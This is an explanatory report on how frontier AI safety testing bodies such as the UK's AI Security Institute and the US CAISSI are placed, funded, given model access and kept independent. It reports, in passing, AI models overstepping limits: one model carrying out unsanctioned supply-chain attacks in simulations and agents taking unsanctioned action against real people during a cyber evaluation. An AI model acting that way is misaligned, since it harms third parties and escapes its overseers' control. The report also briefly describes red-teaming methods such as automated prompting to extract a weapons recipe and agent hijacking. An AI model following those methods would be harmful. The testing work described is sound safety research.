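# Where a frontier AI safety body should sit: in a regulator, in a ministry or on its own

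## What does it mean to place a frontier AI safety body?

A frontier AI safety body is a public body with a mandate to test the most capable AI models for serious risks and report what it finds. Most of these risks could hurt many people at once, such as help with biological weapons or large cyber-attacks. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two bodies in November 2023, each called an AI Safety Institute. The UK renamed its body the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The US body became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and then, by October 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

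Placing a frontier AI safety body means deciding who appoints its head, sets its budget and controls what it publishes, and what law, if any, it rests on. Governments have chosen differently. AISI belongs to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government. CAISSI sits in a standards agency. The European Union's AI Office is itself a regulator, and Japan put its institute in an agency that promotes information technology.

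A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time, so the threshold rises as models improve. Governments used roughly that definition in the declaration they signed at Bletchley Park in November 2023. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) traces the new bodies' focus on safety to that declaration. The United States now also has a narrower test, set out in the White House executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* of 2 June 2026. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of cyber capability. A model with alarming capabilities in biology but mediocre hacking ability could therefore fall outside the test.

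### One test, from handover to publication

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* puts the model at the company's own Critical level for cyber capability, which means that, with the right tools, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that AISI had the model before the public did (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). Testing a model before its public release is called pre-deployment testing.

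AISI's testers probe models through both conversation and automated prompting. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report from May 2026, describes four AISI experts trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. The chatbot declined at first. The testers then ran an algorithm that sent it thousands of automated questions and prompts, and it eventually gave them a list of materials and a recipe. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from what was then the newest ChatGPT. AISI also observed Astra in simulations, where it carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people install, in order to reach them) more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

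AISI normally hands its results to the company, which tries to fix the weakness and reports back. The results also go to national security partners and to counterparts abroad, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. Publication comes last and is optional, so the public sees only the tests that someone chose to publish. AISI put the Astra finding on its blog on 28 September. But when a member of Parliament asked which companies had handed over their latest models, the minister replied in January 2026 that the government gives no running commentary on models under test (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

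### Depth of access

What a tester finds depends partly on how much access it has to the model. At the lowest level, it sends ordinary queries, as any customer can. At the next, the developer supplies a version with the safeguards off, often called "helpful-only", so that the tester can measure what the model can do separately from what the filters let through. The third level is access to the model's internal reasoning, or chain of thought, which is the text it writes on the way to an answer. The highest level is access to the weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Anyone who holds them can run the model on their own machines and alter it.

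The law firm Burges Salmon summarises two tests of OpenAI systems in which the testers had much more than minimal access. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, AISI worked with helpful-only variants and could read the chain of thought of the monitor that watches for unsafe use. It found more than a dozen vulnerabilities, and OpenAI changed its product and retrained its filters in response. CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent by combining ordinary software flaws with agent hijacking (slipping hostile instructions to a system that acts on its own). Its proof-of-concept attack, which under certain conditions gave an intruder remote control of a session, succeeded about half the time. OpenAI released fixes within one business day. Burges Salmon credits the deep access for the quality of these findings, which is plausible, but it bases this judgement on two collaborations, without a controlled comparison with shallower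 tests.

Testers get the highest level of access to open-weight models without asking, because developers publish these models for anyone to download. CAISI assessed one, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, after its release in June 2026. The developer of a closed model decides how much access to give, unless a law requires access. The usual arrangement is voluntary access, which a company grants by agreement and may withdraw. Companies agree partly to get free expertise and partly to keep stricter rules away. In September 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, left AISI out of the pre-release tests of its Mythos 5.1 model, the first time it had done so.

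### Four meanings of "independent"

People generally want the tester to be independent, but independence can refer to at least four relationships, and a body can be independent in one but not in another.

A testing body is independent of ministers if no politician can dismiss its head over an unwelcome result or withhold a report. Neither AISI nor CAISSI has much of this independence. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, has also served as the Prime Minister's AI adviser, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Two former officials told the Associated Press, for *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), that CAISSI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. They spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI. The same story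 calls CAISSI an "independent division" of the Commerce Department, but that description does not establish that it is independent of politicians.

A safety body's independence from AI companies depends on who pays for it, where its staff come from and how it gets access to models. The government funds AISI, but some of its staff come from technology firms, and it sees closed models only because their makers agree. That dependence creates a risk of capture, in which a public body drifts towards the interests of those it examines or relies on. No minister runs private evaluation firms, but they are more exposed to the companies than a ministry's tester is. The Associated Press points out that AI companies can limit these firms' access and dispense with their evaluations.

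Independence from regulators means that the people who find a flaw cannot punish the company responsible. AISI and CAISI have this independence almost by default, because neither has regulatory powers. The EU's AI Office lacks it because it is the regulator, but that also makes it less dependent on the companies' goodwill.

That leaves the promoters of AI, the officials whose job is to spread its use. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* fact sheet, published in July 2026, records the move of AI strategy, public-sector AI adoption and AISI into the Cabinet Office. Their aims overlapped before the move. When ministers renamed the institute, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* presented it as a way to raise confidence in AI and increase its use across the economy. The American body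 has a stronger version of the same brief. *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, published by CAISSI's parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists both testing models and guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. No single adjective can describe AISI's position, because it is separate from any regulator but shares a department with the promoters.

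### What to check

It is more useful to ask six narrower things, each of which has an answer that somebody can look up.

Placing a safety body includes deciding who appoints and dismisses its head. In April 2026 CAISI's new director lost the job within days of getting it. The next one resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. The Associated Press gives no reason for the dismissal, but the speed of it suggests that nothing in CAISI's set-up protects its director.

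Placing a safety body includes deciding who sets its budget and pay. CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to the Associated Press. Araujo and colleagues recorded the same $10 million for 2024/2025, so the budget has not grown even as AI models have advanced. The British government announced an extra £120 million for AISI in October 2026, The Straits Times reports in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Even generous funding may not be secure, however, because a government can withdraw it in a later budget. Pay matters because a testing body recruits from the same small pool of people as the companies it tests.

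Placing a safety body also means deciding who clears its publications. In June 2026 a US senator wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models, according to the Office of Senator Budd (2026). Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, names one of those officials, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, as one of the people who gave the order. NIST still lists the assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, and the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes guidance on AI incidents that CAISI helped write and that came out on 16 October. However, test results on American models seem to have stopped appearing.

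A body has statutory footing when an act of the legislature establishes it in law and sets out its duties and powers. AISI has no such act, and it changed departments because the Prime Minister decided it should. A statute can also require a body to answer to the legislature. Without one in place for AISI, the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to the institute's director in September because its July request for a meeting had gone almost two months without confirmation, and the date on offer fell in a recess.

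A safety body can compel access if it has a legal right to demand a model or information, with a penalty for refusal. AISI has no such power. After Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex argued that an institute relying on volunteered models "has no teeth". The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* notes, however, that AISI had tested Astra only days earlier. By October AISI was testing the newest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but still under voluntary agreements, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

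The power to stop a release is separate from the power to examine a model, and a safety body may have the second without the first. The American order of June 2026 grants neither. It provides for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they pass it to other trusted partners, and it states that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. Officials finalised the framework in August, but the White House had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September, so outsiders could not check what the developers had agreed to.

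### The "first wave", and where the bodies sit now

AI safety bodies looked easier to classify in October 2024, when Araujo and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, grouped the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave". All three were governmental, technical and focused on the safety of advanced AI, and none had regulatory powers. They worked on research, standards and international cooperation. Safety evaluations were central to that work, although only the British institute had by then published significant work on concrete evaluations. Araujo and colleagues left out the EU's AI Office because it regulates. They also left out the bodies in Singapore, Canada and France because they were too new, too little documented or, in France's case, more focused on innovation.

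They thought the lack of hard powers was largely an advantage, because small expert bodies could move quickly and avoid political friction. They also thought that government status alone probably helped these bodies get access to models, since a company that refused might face tougher enforcement later. They noted the complaint that closeness to industry might affect the institutes' impartiality. Their view on access has held up fairly well, except in the case of Mythos 5.1, but their view on political friction has not, at least in the United States, where a technical remit did not protect the director or the reports.

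More countries have since set up similar bodies. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) names South Korea among those that followed the British model, and the New York Times report adds India and Australia. Australia's institute signed a research pact with AISI in May 2026, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. Governments keep moving and renaming these bodies, so the date of the evidence matters. The parent organisations listed for the British and American bodies come from official 2026 pages. The entries for the EU, Japan, Singapore, Canada and France describe the situation in October 2024 and may have changed. "Unconfirmed" marks a point the evidence does not cover.

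| Jurisdiction | Body | Parent | Legal basis | Power to compel access | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | AI Security Institute | Cabinet Office | Prime Minister's decision | No | UK government, July 2026 |
| US | CAISSI | NIST, Department of Commerce | Executive decision | No | NIST, November 2026 |
| EU | AI Office | European Commission | EU AI Act | Yes | Araujo and colleagues, 2024 |
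| Japan | AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency, economy ministry | Unconfirmed | No | Araujo and colleagues, 2024 |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre | Unconfirmed (an existing body with a new role) | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Araujo and colleagues, 2024 |
| Canada | AI Safety Institute | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Araujo and colleagues, 2024 |
| France | AI Evaluation Center | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Araujo and colleagues, 2024 |
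| South Korea | Counterpart to AISI | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | OECD, 2026 |
| India | Counterpart to AISI | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | The Indian Express, 2026 |
| Australia | AI Safety Institute | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2026 |

Of the four bodies whose parent is clear, only the AI Office can compel access to models, and it is also the only regulator. So none of the four is both legally entitled to see models and separate from the people who enforce the rules.

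## Why do AI companies let a government body test unreleased models?

AISI has no legal right to see a closed model, yet the largest developers let it test theirs before release. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament on 8 July 2026 that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI had all given AISI pre-deployment access to their recent core models, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. Their reasons for agreeing matter for where a tester should sit, because moving it to a different parent body can strengthen some and remove others.

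### What a company gains

The most obvious benefit to companies is that they can fix faults before their customers or enemies find them. By May 2026 AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, according to a New York Times report republished in The Star, a Malaysian newspaper. An AISI computer scientist said of the companies, "They actually strengthen their system with us." AISI found a dozen or more vulnerabilities concerning biological weapons in GPT-5, and OpenAI fixed them all before release, according to *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, an article from the American think tank CEPA.

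A company can also get a list of faults from a private evaluator. METR, a research institute in Berkeley, tests whether models can replicate on their own, and Apollo Research in London tests them for deception. A government tester therefore has to offer something more, which is secret knowledge. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government's founding paper for AISI, claims that only governments can run national security evaluations, because the work needs "very sensitive knowledge". To judge whether a chatbot's answer would help someone build a weapon, a tester has to know which steps would-be attackers find hard, and some of that is classified. AISI can offer this knowledge only while it has security-cleared staff and good relations with the intelligence agencies. An American company may get much the same from its own government's classified benchmarking.

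Outside testing can also make a company's claims about its model more credible. When the British government wrote the founding paper, most evaluations of the most advanced models took place inside the companies that made them, and no outsider could verify the results. Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos model too dangerous to release, and AISI was the only non-American body that got access to assess it. Within a week AISI published an evaluation warning that Mythos could hack into critical infrastructure that had previously been secure, which supported Anthropic's judgement. But the AI Safety Institute wrote after its first year that its tests are not "government safety certificates", and it never endorses a model as safe, so a company can't truthfully say that its model passed.

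Companies may also gain goodwill, though its value is harder to measure. A cooperative company can hope for lighter rules, or at least for rules written by people who understand its product. The alternative to cooperation might be legislation, which Narayan said in July could eventually form part of the government's approach. Companies also learn what officials worry about. techUK (2024), the British technology trade body, told its members that AISI's progress showed them which risks the institute was prioritising and that they could take this into account in their own development work.

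In 2023, the founding paper proposed that companies could also benefit from AISI acting as a "trusted intermediary" that passes warnings between them. Competition law and worries about intellectual property limit what rivals can tell each other, so a company that discovers a new way around its safeguards may be unable to warn the others.

### What a company risks

A leak is the most serious risk, because a company can't take back stolen weights. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), matches types of access to types of threat, including theft of intellectual property, tampering with the model and adversaries turning it into a weapon. RUSI researcher Louise Marie Hurel describes these risks as "poorly mapped and inadequately standardised" in Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds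 AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*. Deeper access gives a thief more to steal. Ordinary queries reveal little that a customer couldn't learn, but someone who stole a helpful-only version would have no safeguards to defeat.

The tester also has secrets to protect, because a developer that saw the test questions could train its model on them and inflate its score. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) use "mutual privacy" to describe the need to protect both the developer's model and the evaluator's test set. A tester with poor security can leak both.

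Testing can also go wrong even if nothing is stolen. In 2026 the AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during a routine cyber evaluation. A developer whose model did this in a government test could face awkward questions, even if the tester had set up the test badly.

Delay and staff time are more ordinary drawbacks. A company racing a rival to release a model may care about losing a single week. Its engineers have to prepare the special version, connect it to the tester's systems and explain odd results, often while trying to finish the product. The testing itself is slow too. In *Under the radar?* (2024), a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that examines data and AI, interviewees said that red teaming (attacking a system to find its flaws) is expensive and time-consuming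 because it needs human experts, and some fields have only a few in the world.

Finally, a company may worry that someone will use the findings against it. The British government designed AISI to limit this worry. AISI's founding paper states that the institute is not a regulator, will not determine regulation and will not be responsible for release decisions. But the paper also states that AISI will share its findings with policymakers and regulators where appropriate, so some risk to the company remains.

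### A worked example with invented numbers

These gains and risks fit into a simple decision rule. A company shares its model if

V > C + pL + qS

where V is the value of the test to the company and C is its cost in time and staff. The chance of a leak is p and the damage from one is L. The chance that the test leads to enforcement is q, and S is what that enforcement would cost the company.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that V = 10 and C = 2. A leak has a 2% chance of happening and would cost 100, so pL = 2. Enforcement would cost 60. If the company puts the chance of enforcement at 5%, then qS = 3 and the total cost is 7, so the company shares and gains 3. If it puts the chance at 20%, then qS = 12 and the total cost is 16. It would lose 6 by sharing, so it refuses unless it expects a penalty above 6 for refusing. Without a penalty, the company stops sharing once q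 exceeds 10%, because (10 − 2 − 2) ÷ 60 = 0.1.

| Situation (all numbers invented) | V | C | pL | qS | Total cost | Expected penalty for refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement unlikely, q = 5% | 10 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 0 | Shares |
| Enforcement likelier, q = 20% | 10 | 2 | 2 | 12 | 16 | 0 | Refuses |
| Enforcement likelier, with a penalty | 10 | 2 | 2 | 12 | 16 | 8 | Shares |
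| Careless tester, p = 6% | 10 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 11 | 0 | Refuses |
| Private firm offers most of the same test | 6 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 0 | Refuses |

In this example, a company stops letting the government body test its models if it fears regulation, if the tester is careless with them, or if the tester offers little that a private evaluator doesn't.

The value of q should include only the extra enforcement that sharing brings, so it is easy to overstate. If a regulator would have discovered a flaw after release, the company would face the cost S even if it kept the tester out, and it might avoid that cost by letting the tester find the flaw early. A company that expects close scrutiny after release therefore has some reason to welcome a test beforehand.

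The rule's biggest omission is that it treats sharing as a yes-or-no choice, when companies can share more or less. A company that shares only to avoid a penalty may hand over as little as the law allows. A legislature can require a company to provide a model, but it would struggle to make the company's engineers volunteer the weakness that most worries them. Compelled access may therefore reveal less than voluntary access. This is an argument from incentives, and a well-drafted law could narrow the gap by specifying what the company must provide.

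The rule also describes a single decision, whereas companies and testers deal with each other repeatedly. A company that gains 3 from each test and releases four models a year would lose 12 a year if the tester shut it out. But the tester can hardly make that threat, since turning away a leading model would defeat its own purpose. The tester has more to fear, because the company may withhold its next model if the tester publishes something that raises the company's estimate of q from 5% to 12%. That risk can make a tester cautious even if nobody bribes or threatens it.

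### The record from 2023 to 2026

The voluntary system dates from 2 November 2023, the second day of the Bletchley Park summit. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the official statement of that day's session, lists ten companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Governments agreed that they had a role in making sure outsiders test frontier models, and the UK government presented this as a move away from leaving safety to the companies alone.

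It is less clear what each company promised. Infosecurity Magazine reported at the time that eight firms had agreed to "deepen" access to their future models, but it listed nine names, not including xAI. A UK government progress report from February 2024 also gave the number as nine. The discrepancy is partly about whether Google and Google DeepMind count as one company. Uncertainty over who signed makes the commitment a weak contract, and it carried no penalty for companies that ignored it.

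In May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* cited press reports that three of the four major developers had failed to give AISI the pre-release access it had requested to their latest models. Later that month the MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*. According to Research Professional News, the committee praised the team AISI had assembled but expressed "major concern" that the institute could not get access to developers' future models.

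Rowe's *MPs on AI* records that the MPs wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused testing and to report its justification. This would have penalised refusal through embarrassment, without legislation. But by January 2026 ministers were declining to say which companies had handed over their latest models. Although naming refusers might have lost the government some of the goodwill it relied on, keeping quiet made it easier for companies to refuse.

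AISI did have some access in this period. In an account of its early work, the AI Security Institute reports that it had published results on four large language models and carried out several pre-deployment tests. The decision rule suggests a reason for the patchy start. AISI was about six months old when the MPs reported, so companies had little evidence that its tests were worth much, and they had almost nothing to lose by refusing. Unsettled terms or worries about security could also explain it, and the companies' reasons are not public.

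The US government signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that gave its institute access to major new models before and after release. The agreements survived a change of president and the institute's renaming as CAISI, which was testing OpenAI's systems in 2025. The White House ordered a wider voluntary framework in June 2026, but its terms were still secret in September. An American developer may have more reason to cooperate with the US government than with the British one, since it may also want federal contracts.

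By the summer of 2026 the British position looked much stronger than it had in 2024. CEPA adds Microsoft to the three companies on Narayan's list and says AISI has evaluated more than 30 frontier models. It also says that AISI's early hiring from Google DeepMind and other leading laboratories helped to build trust. Five of the ten companies named at Bletchley are still missing from these accounts: Amazon Web Services, Inflection AI, Meta, Mistral AI and xAI. Their absence does not prove that they refused, and some may have had no frontier model to test. The public evidence therefore shows cooperation only from a handful of leading developers, for the models they regard as core.

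Even that cooperation can stop for reasons that have little to do with the tester. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the White House asked American laboratories in September to hold new models back from AISI, and that access returned only after 17 days. The arrangement is still voluntary. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by 10 Downing Street on 1 December 2026, the Prime Minister "asked" AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation.

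### How much the testers see

The number of companies that cooperate is a poor measure of the quality of the tests. In May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute found that testers could usually only send prompts through an API, the connection that lets one program query another, and could not see the training data. That is close to the access a paying customer gets. The later tests of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, with the safeguards off, went much deeper, but they relied on access from one company, OpenAI, and other developers may give less.

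The length of a tester's access matters as much as its depth. AISI published its Mythos evaluation within a week, and the American framework allows up to 30 days. A week is plenty for an attack like the six-hour one on ChatGPT. It is probably too short for some of AISI's other studies, which measure whether access to an AI model makes novices or computer science undergraduates better at potentially harmful tasks. For these, AISI has to recruit and train participants and compare them with people who work without the model. A company that allows only a few days therefore limits which risks the tester can examine, perhaps without meaning to.

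It also matters which version is tested, because small changes to a product built on a model can alter its behaviour unpredictably and override safety features. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns of a "bait-and-switch", in which testers learn little about the model that reaches the public because they examined a different one. This can happen without dishonesty, since companies keep adjusting their products up to release and afterwards. The problem is worse for agents, whose behaviour depends on their tools, passwords and network access. eWeek notes that any future British testing law would have to specify whether it covers the base model alone or the agent with its tools and access.

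Readers of evaluation reports often can't tell how good a test was. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most of the reports it studied left out the evaluators' conflicts of interest and the level and type of access they had, and it proposes a standard form for recording both. Readers who learn only that a government body tested a model before release don't know whether the body had a month with the safeguards off or three days with an ordinary account.

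### What stays confidential

Companies share more readily when they trust the tester to keep secrets, and AISI's publication rules give it wide discretion to do so. In May 2024 a minister told Parliament that AISI would publish its findings where appropriate, taking account of "proprietary, sensitive, or national security-related information", according to Parallel Parliament. The proprietary ground protects the company and the security ground protects the public, but "sensitive" could cover almost anything.

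There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. A full account of how to defeat a model's safeguards would also be instructions for doing it. techUK told its members that the AI Safety Institute (AISI) would not disclose its methods or detailed results, so that nobody could use them to manipulate the tests. AISI itself said it could not release all its results because they often contain sensitive material.

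Citing security as a reason to withhold test results can also hide a finding that is merely embarrassing, and outsiders cannot tell which it is. The tester could reduce this problem by publishing a brief record of each test, with the date, the model version, the depth of access and whether it found serious flaws. That would not help an attacker much. But because access is voluntary, even this record might put off a company that did not want the public to know its first version had failed.

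### Do the companies shape the tests?

Critics argue that a body which needs companies' permission to see a model will end up choosing tests the companies like and publishing findings they can accept. The Ada Lovelace Institute makes a version of this argument, based on conversations with dozens of evaluators in industry, academia and civil society, and with experts on safety in sectors such as pharmaceuticals. Many evaluators told its researchers that current practice suits companies better than it suits the public or regulators. Commercial incentives inside the large technology firms favour testing for performance and for problems that could damage the firm's reputation over testing for problems that might do more harm to society.

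Interviewees in the longer study gave some idea of how this happens. They described the choice of prominent benchmarks (standard sets of questions for comparing models) as "close to arbitrary", and said some were used simply because major developers used them. One said that clients were asking for red teaming because they thought regulators cared about it. The field has taken many of its practices from the companies, and a government tester that recruits from those companies may adopt the same practices.

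Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) examined six developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and concluded that they similarly act as gatekeepers for outside researchers, so they can favour research that fits their own priorities or is less commercially threatening.

This evidence is suggestive, but it does not show that a company has ever altered an AISI test. The Ada Lovelace Institute's sharpest finding concerns evaluation practice in general and the incentives inside companies. Mozilla looked at independent researchers, who have much less standing than a government. The case against AISI rests mostly on its dependence on companies for access. AISI lists pre-deployment access and "privileged access" to companies' development approaches among the resources that let it move fast, which gives it a reason to avoid upsetting the companies that provide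 them. Such dependence can lead to capture even if every tester is honest.

Defenders of the AI Security Institute (AISI) can answer that it has published plenty of unwelcome findings. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, drew on two years of testing. A headline result was that testers could get around the safeguards of every system they had tried, though some companies' safeguards were stronger than others. AISI has also disclosed the accident in its own cyber testing. In November 2026 it wrote to the Prime Minister that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

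These publications are some evidence against the critics' claim, though not all of them test it. A finding that every company has the same weakness gives no single company much reason to retaliate. The Mythos warning supported Anthropic's own account of its model, and the letter to the Prime Minister was about the whole field. The Astra result is better evidence, because AISI published that unflattering comparison with OpenAI's earlier models in the same month that OpenAI released the new one. A tester that published only what companies like would probably not have done that. But this is one case, and OpenAI had already given the model its own highest rating for cyber risk. A finding that flatly contradicted a company's safety claims just before a launch would be a stronger test. The public would not know if AISI had made such a finding and kept it private.

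Publication also can't settle what happens after a disagreement. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, uses a standard account of accountability, which requires that someone can observe the conduct, demand a justification for it and impose consequences. Voluntary testing meets part of the first requirement. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified the same gap in November in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which says that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents or action when the public assessment of a model differs from the company's.

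In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed giving AISI and the sectoral regulators legal powers to demand models, training data and documents, and to block unsafe releases. In July 2026 it called for a dedicated regulator that could compel access for testing and set conditions for release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The powers to compel access and to act on findings have to be introduced together. With the invented numbers, if a government lets findings lead to enforcement but leaves access voluntary, the company's total cost rises from 7 to 16 and the government loses access to the model. Adding an expected penalty of 8 for refusal restores access, though perhaps without the engineers' help.

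## What happens when the body sits in a ministry?

AISI cannot punish a company that refuses to hand over a model, so it has relied on ministers. They secured its funding, let it pay unusual salaries and argued its case with companies and foreign governments. They also changed its name, remit and parent, and none of those changes needed a vote in Parliament.

### From Downing Street to the Cabinet Office

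In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at 10 Downing Street. They told him that AI's abilities were accelerating, and he later recalled that the pace had surprised even them. The New York Times report republished in The Star traces the AI Safety Institute (AISI) to that meeting. The same year, Sunak's government set up the £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce, later called the Frontier AI Taskforce. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, reported directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary. The taskforce became AISI in November 2023.

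The new institute was a directorate, an ordinary management unit, of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). A directorate has no board, and its director reports through the normal civil service chain of command. According to DSIT's accounting officer system statement (DSIT, 2026), authority runs from the permanent secretary, the department's top official, to directors general and then to directors, and the permanent secretary is personally accountable to Parliament for the department's money.

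The statement also lists the department's arm's-length bodies, which ministers fund but do not run day to day. The list includes the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which pays for high-risk research, but not AISI. ARIA has an independent board and its own accounting officer, who answers to Parliament for its funds.

The Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, announced the first big change to the institute in a speech at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, when he renamed it the AI Security Institute. Kyle said in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that the institute's staff were scientists, not politicians, and were not looking into freedom of speech or deciding what counts as bias. Parliament received a statement ten days later, and Kyle (2025) wrote that same day to Chi Onwurah, the MP who chairs the Science, Innovation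 and Technology Committee.

Kyle's letter explained the name and also said he had "instructed the Institute" to take a leading role in testing models wherever they came from, open or closed. He had created a criminal misuse team in the Institute to work with the Home Office on research into crime and security problems. Other parts of his department would deal with bias.

It is debatable how much this changed. The statement on the UK Parliament website presents the new name as a better description of the priorities the team had always had. That is mostly fair, because the institute had worked on weapons and cyber-attacks from the start, and Kyle's letter kept in its remit the risk that models themselves could cause harm, as well as the people who misuse them. But the UK government's 2023 founding paper had included biased outputs among the harms to study, so the remit did become narrower.

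Some critics objected more to the institute's new direction than to its narrower focus. In its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, the AI Now Institute took the UK institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a sign that the government was moving towards using frontier AI in defence. Kyle described the partnership as a way to assess what advanced AI can do in sciences with both civilian and military uses. The two accounts are compatible, since a ministry can use the same test results to guard against a capability or to acquire it.

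The second, larger change came on 22 July 2026, when a new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT, which had existed for less than three and a half years. The business department took over science and innovation, the culture department got the Government Digital Service, and AISI moved to the Cabinet Office along with AI strategy and public-sector AI adoption. Computer Weekly reported that a minister told the House of Lords AISI would be part of the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. That office combines Downing Street with the core of the Cabinet Office, so the move brought AISI closer to the Prime Minister than it had been since it was a taskforce.

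The UK government's fact sheet on the changes also announced a new agency to run civil service recruitment, pensions and security vetting "at arm's length". Ministers could have put the AI tester at arm's length too, but they didn't. They may have had good reasons, because the tester, unlike a pensions office, needs to brief the Prime Minister.

Two months later, at the end of September 2026, AISI's best-known scientist, Jade Leung, gave up her two full-time posts as its chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. She did so for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She became AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, a new unit (unrelated to the 2023 taskforce) that runs the government's overall AI strategy. She also took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's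 Hoover Institution.

The appointment keeps the people who test models in contact with the people who make policy, but it also gives Leung two jobs that could conflict. As vice-chair, she has an interest in AISI reporting whatever it finds, while the taskforce she advises is meant to unlock AI's opportunities for growth. She advises it on security, which should limit the conflict, but the announcement doesn't cover what happens if AISI's findings embarrass the taskforce.

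### What ministers gave it

DSIT (2026) gives the clearest official figures in its annual report and accounts, which it published eight days before Burnham abolished it.

| Item | Figure |
|---|---|
| AISI, research budget for 2026–27 to 2029–30 | £240 million |
| The same, average per year | £60 million |
| ARIA, same four years | £1.2 billion |
| All DSIT research and development, same four years | £58.5 billion |
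| AISI technical staff | Over 100 |
| Advanced models AISI had tested | More than 30 |

AISI was cheap for its department, at about 0.4% of the research budget and a fifth of what ARIA was due to receive, but it was very well funded compared with its American counterpart. Its £240 million was also a political decision. The money came from the 2025 Spending Review, as part of £2 billion for the government's plan to exploit AI, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Kyle had changed the institute's name four months earlier. A security body with a place in the growth plan was probably easier to defend to the Treasury than a safety body outside it, though the timing doesn't prove that the new name brought in the money.

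More money followed the move to the Cabinet Office. Besides the extra £120 million for AISI in October 2026, the November Budget put £500 million towards several purposes, including frontier AI testing, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. 10 Downing Street did not say how much of the £500 million was for AISI.

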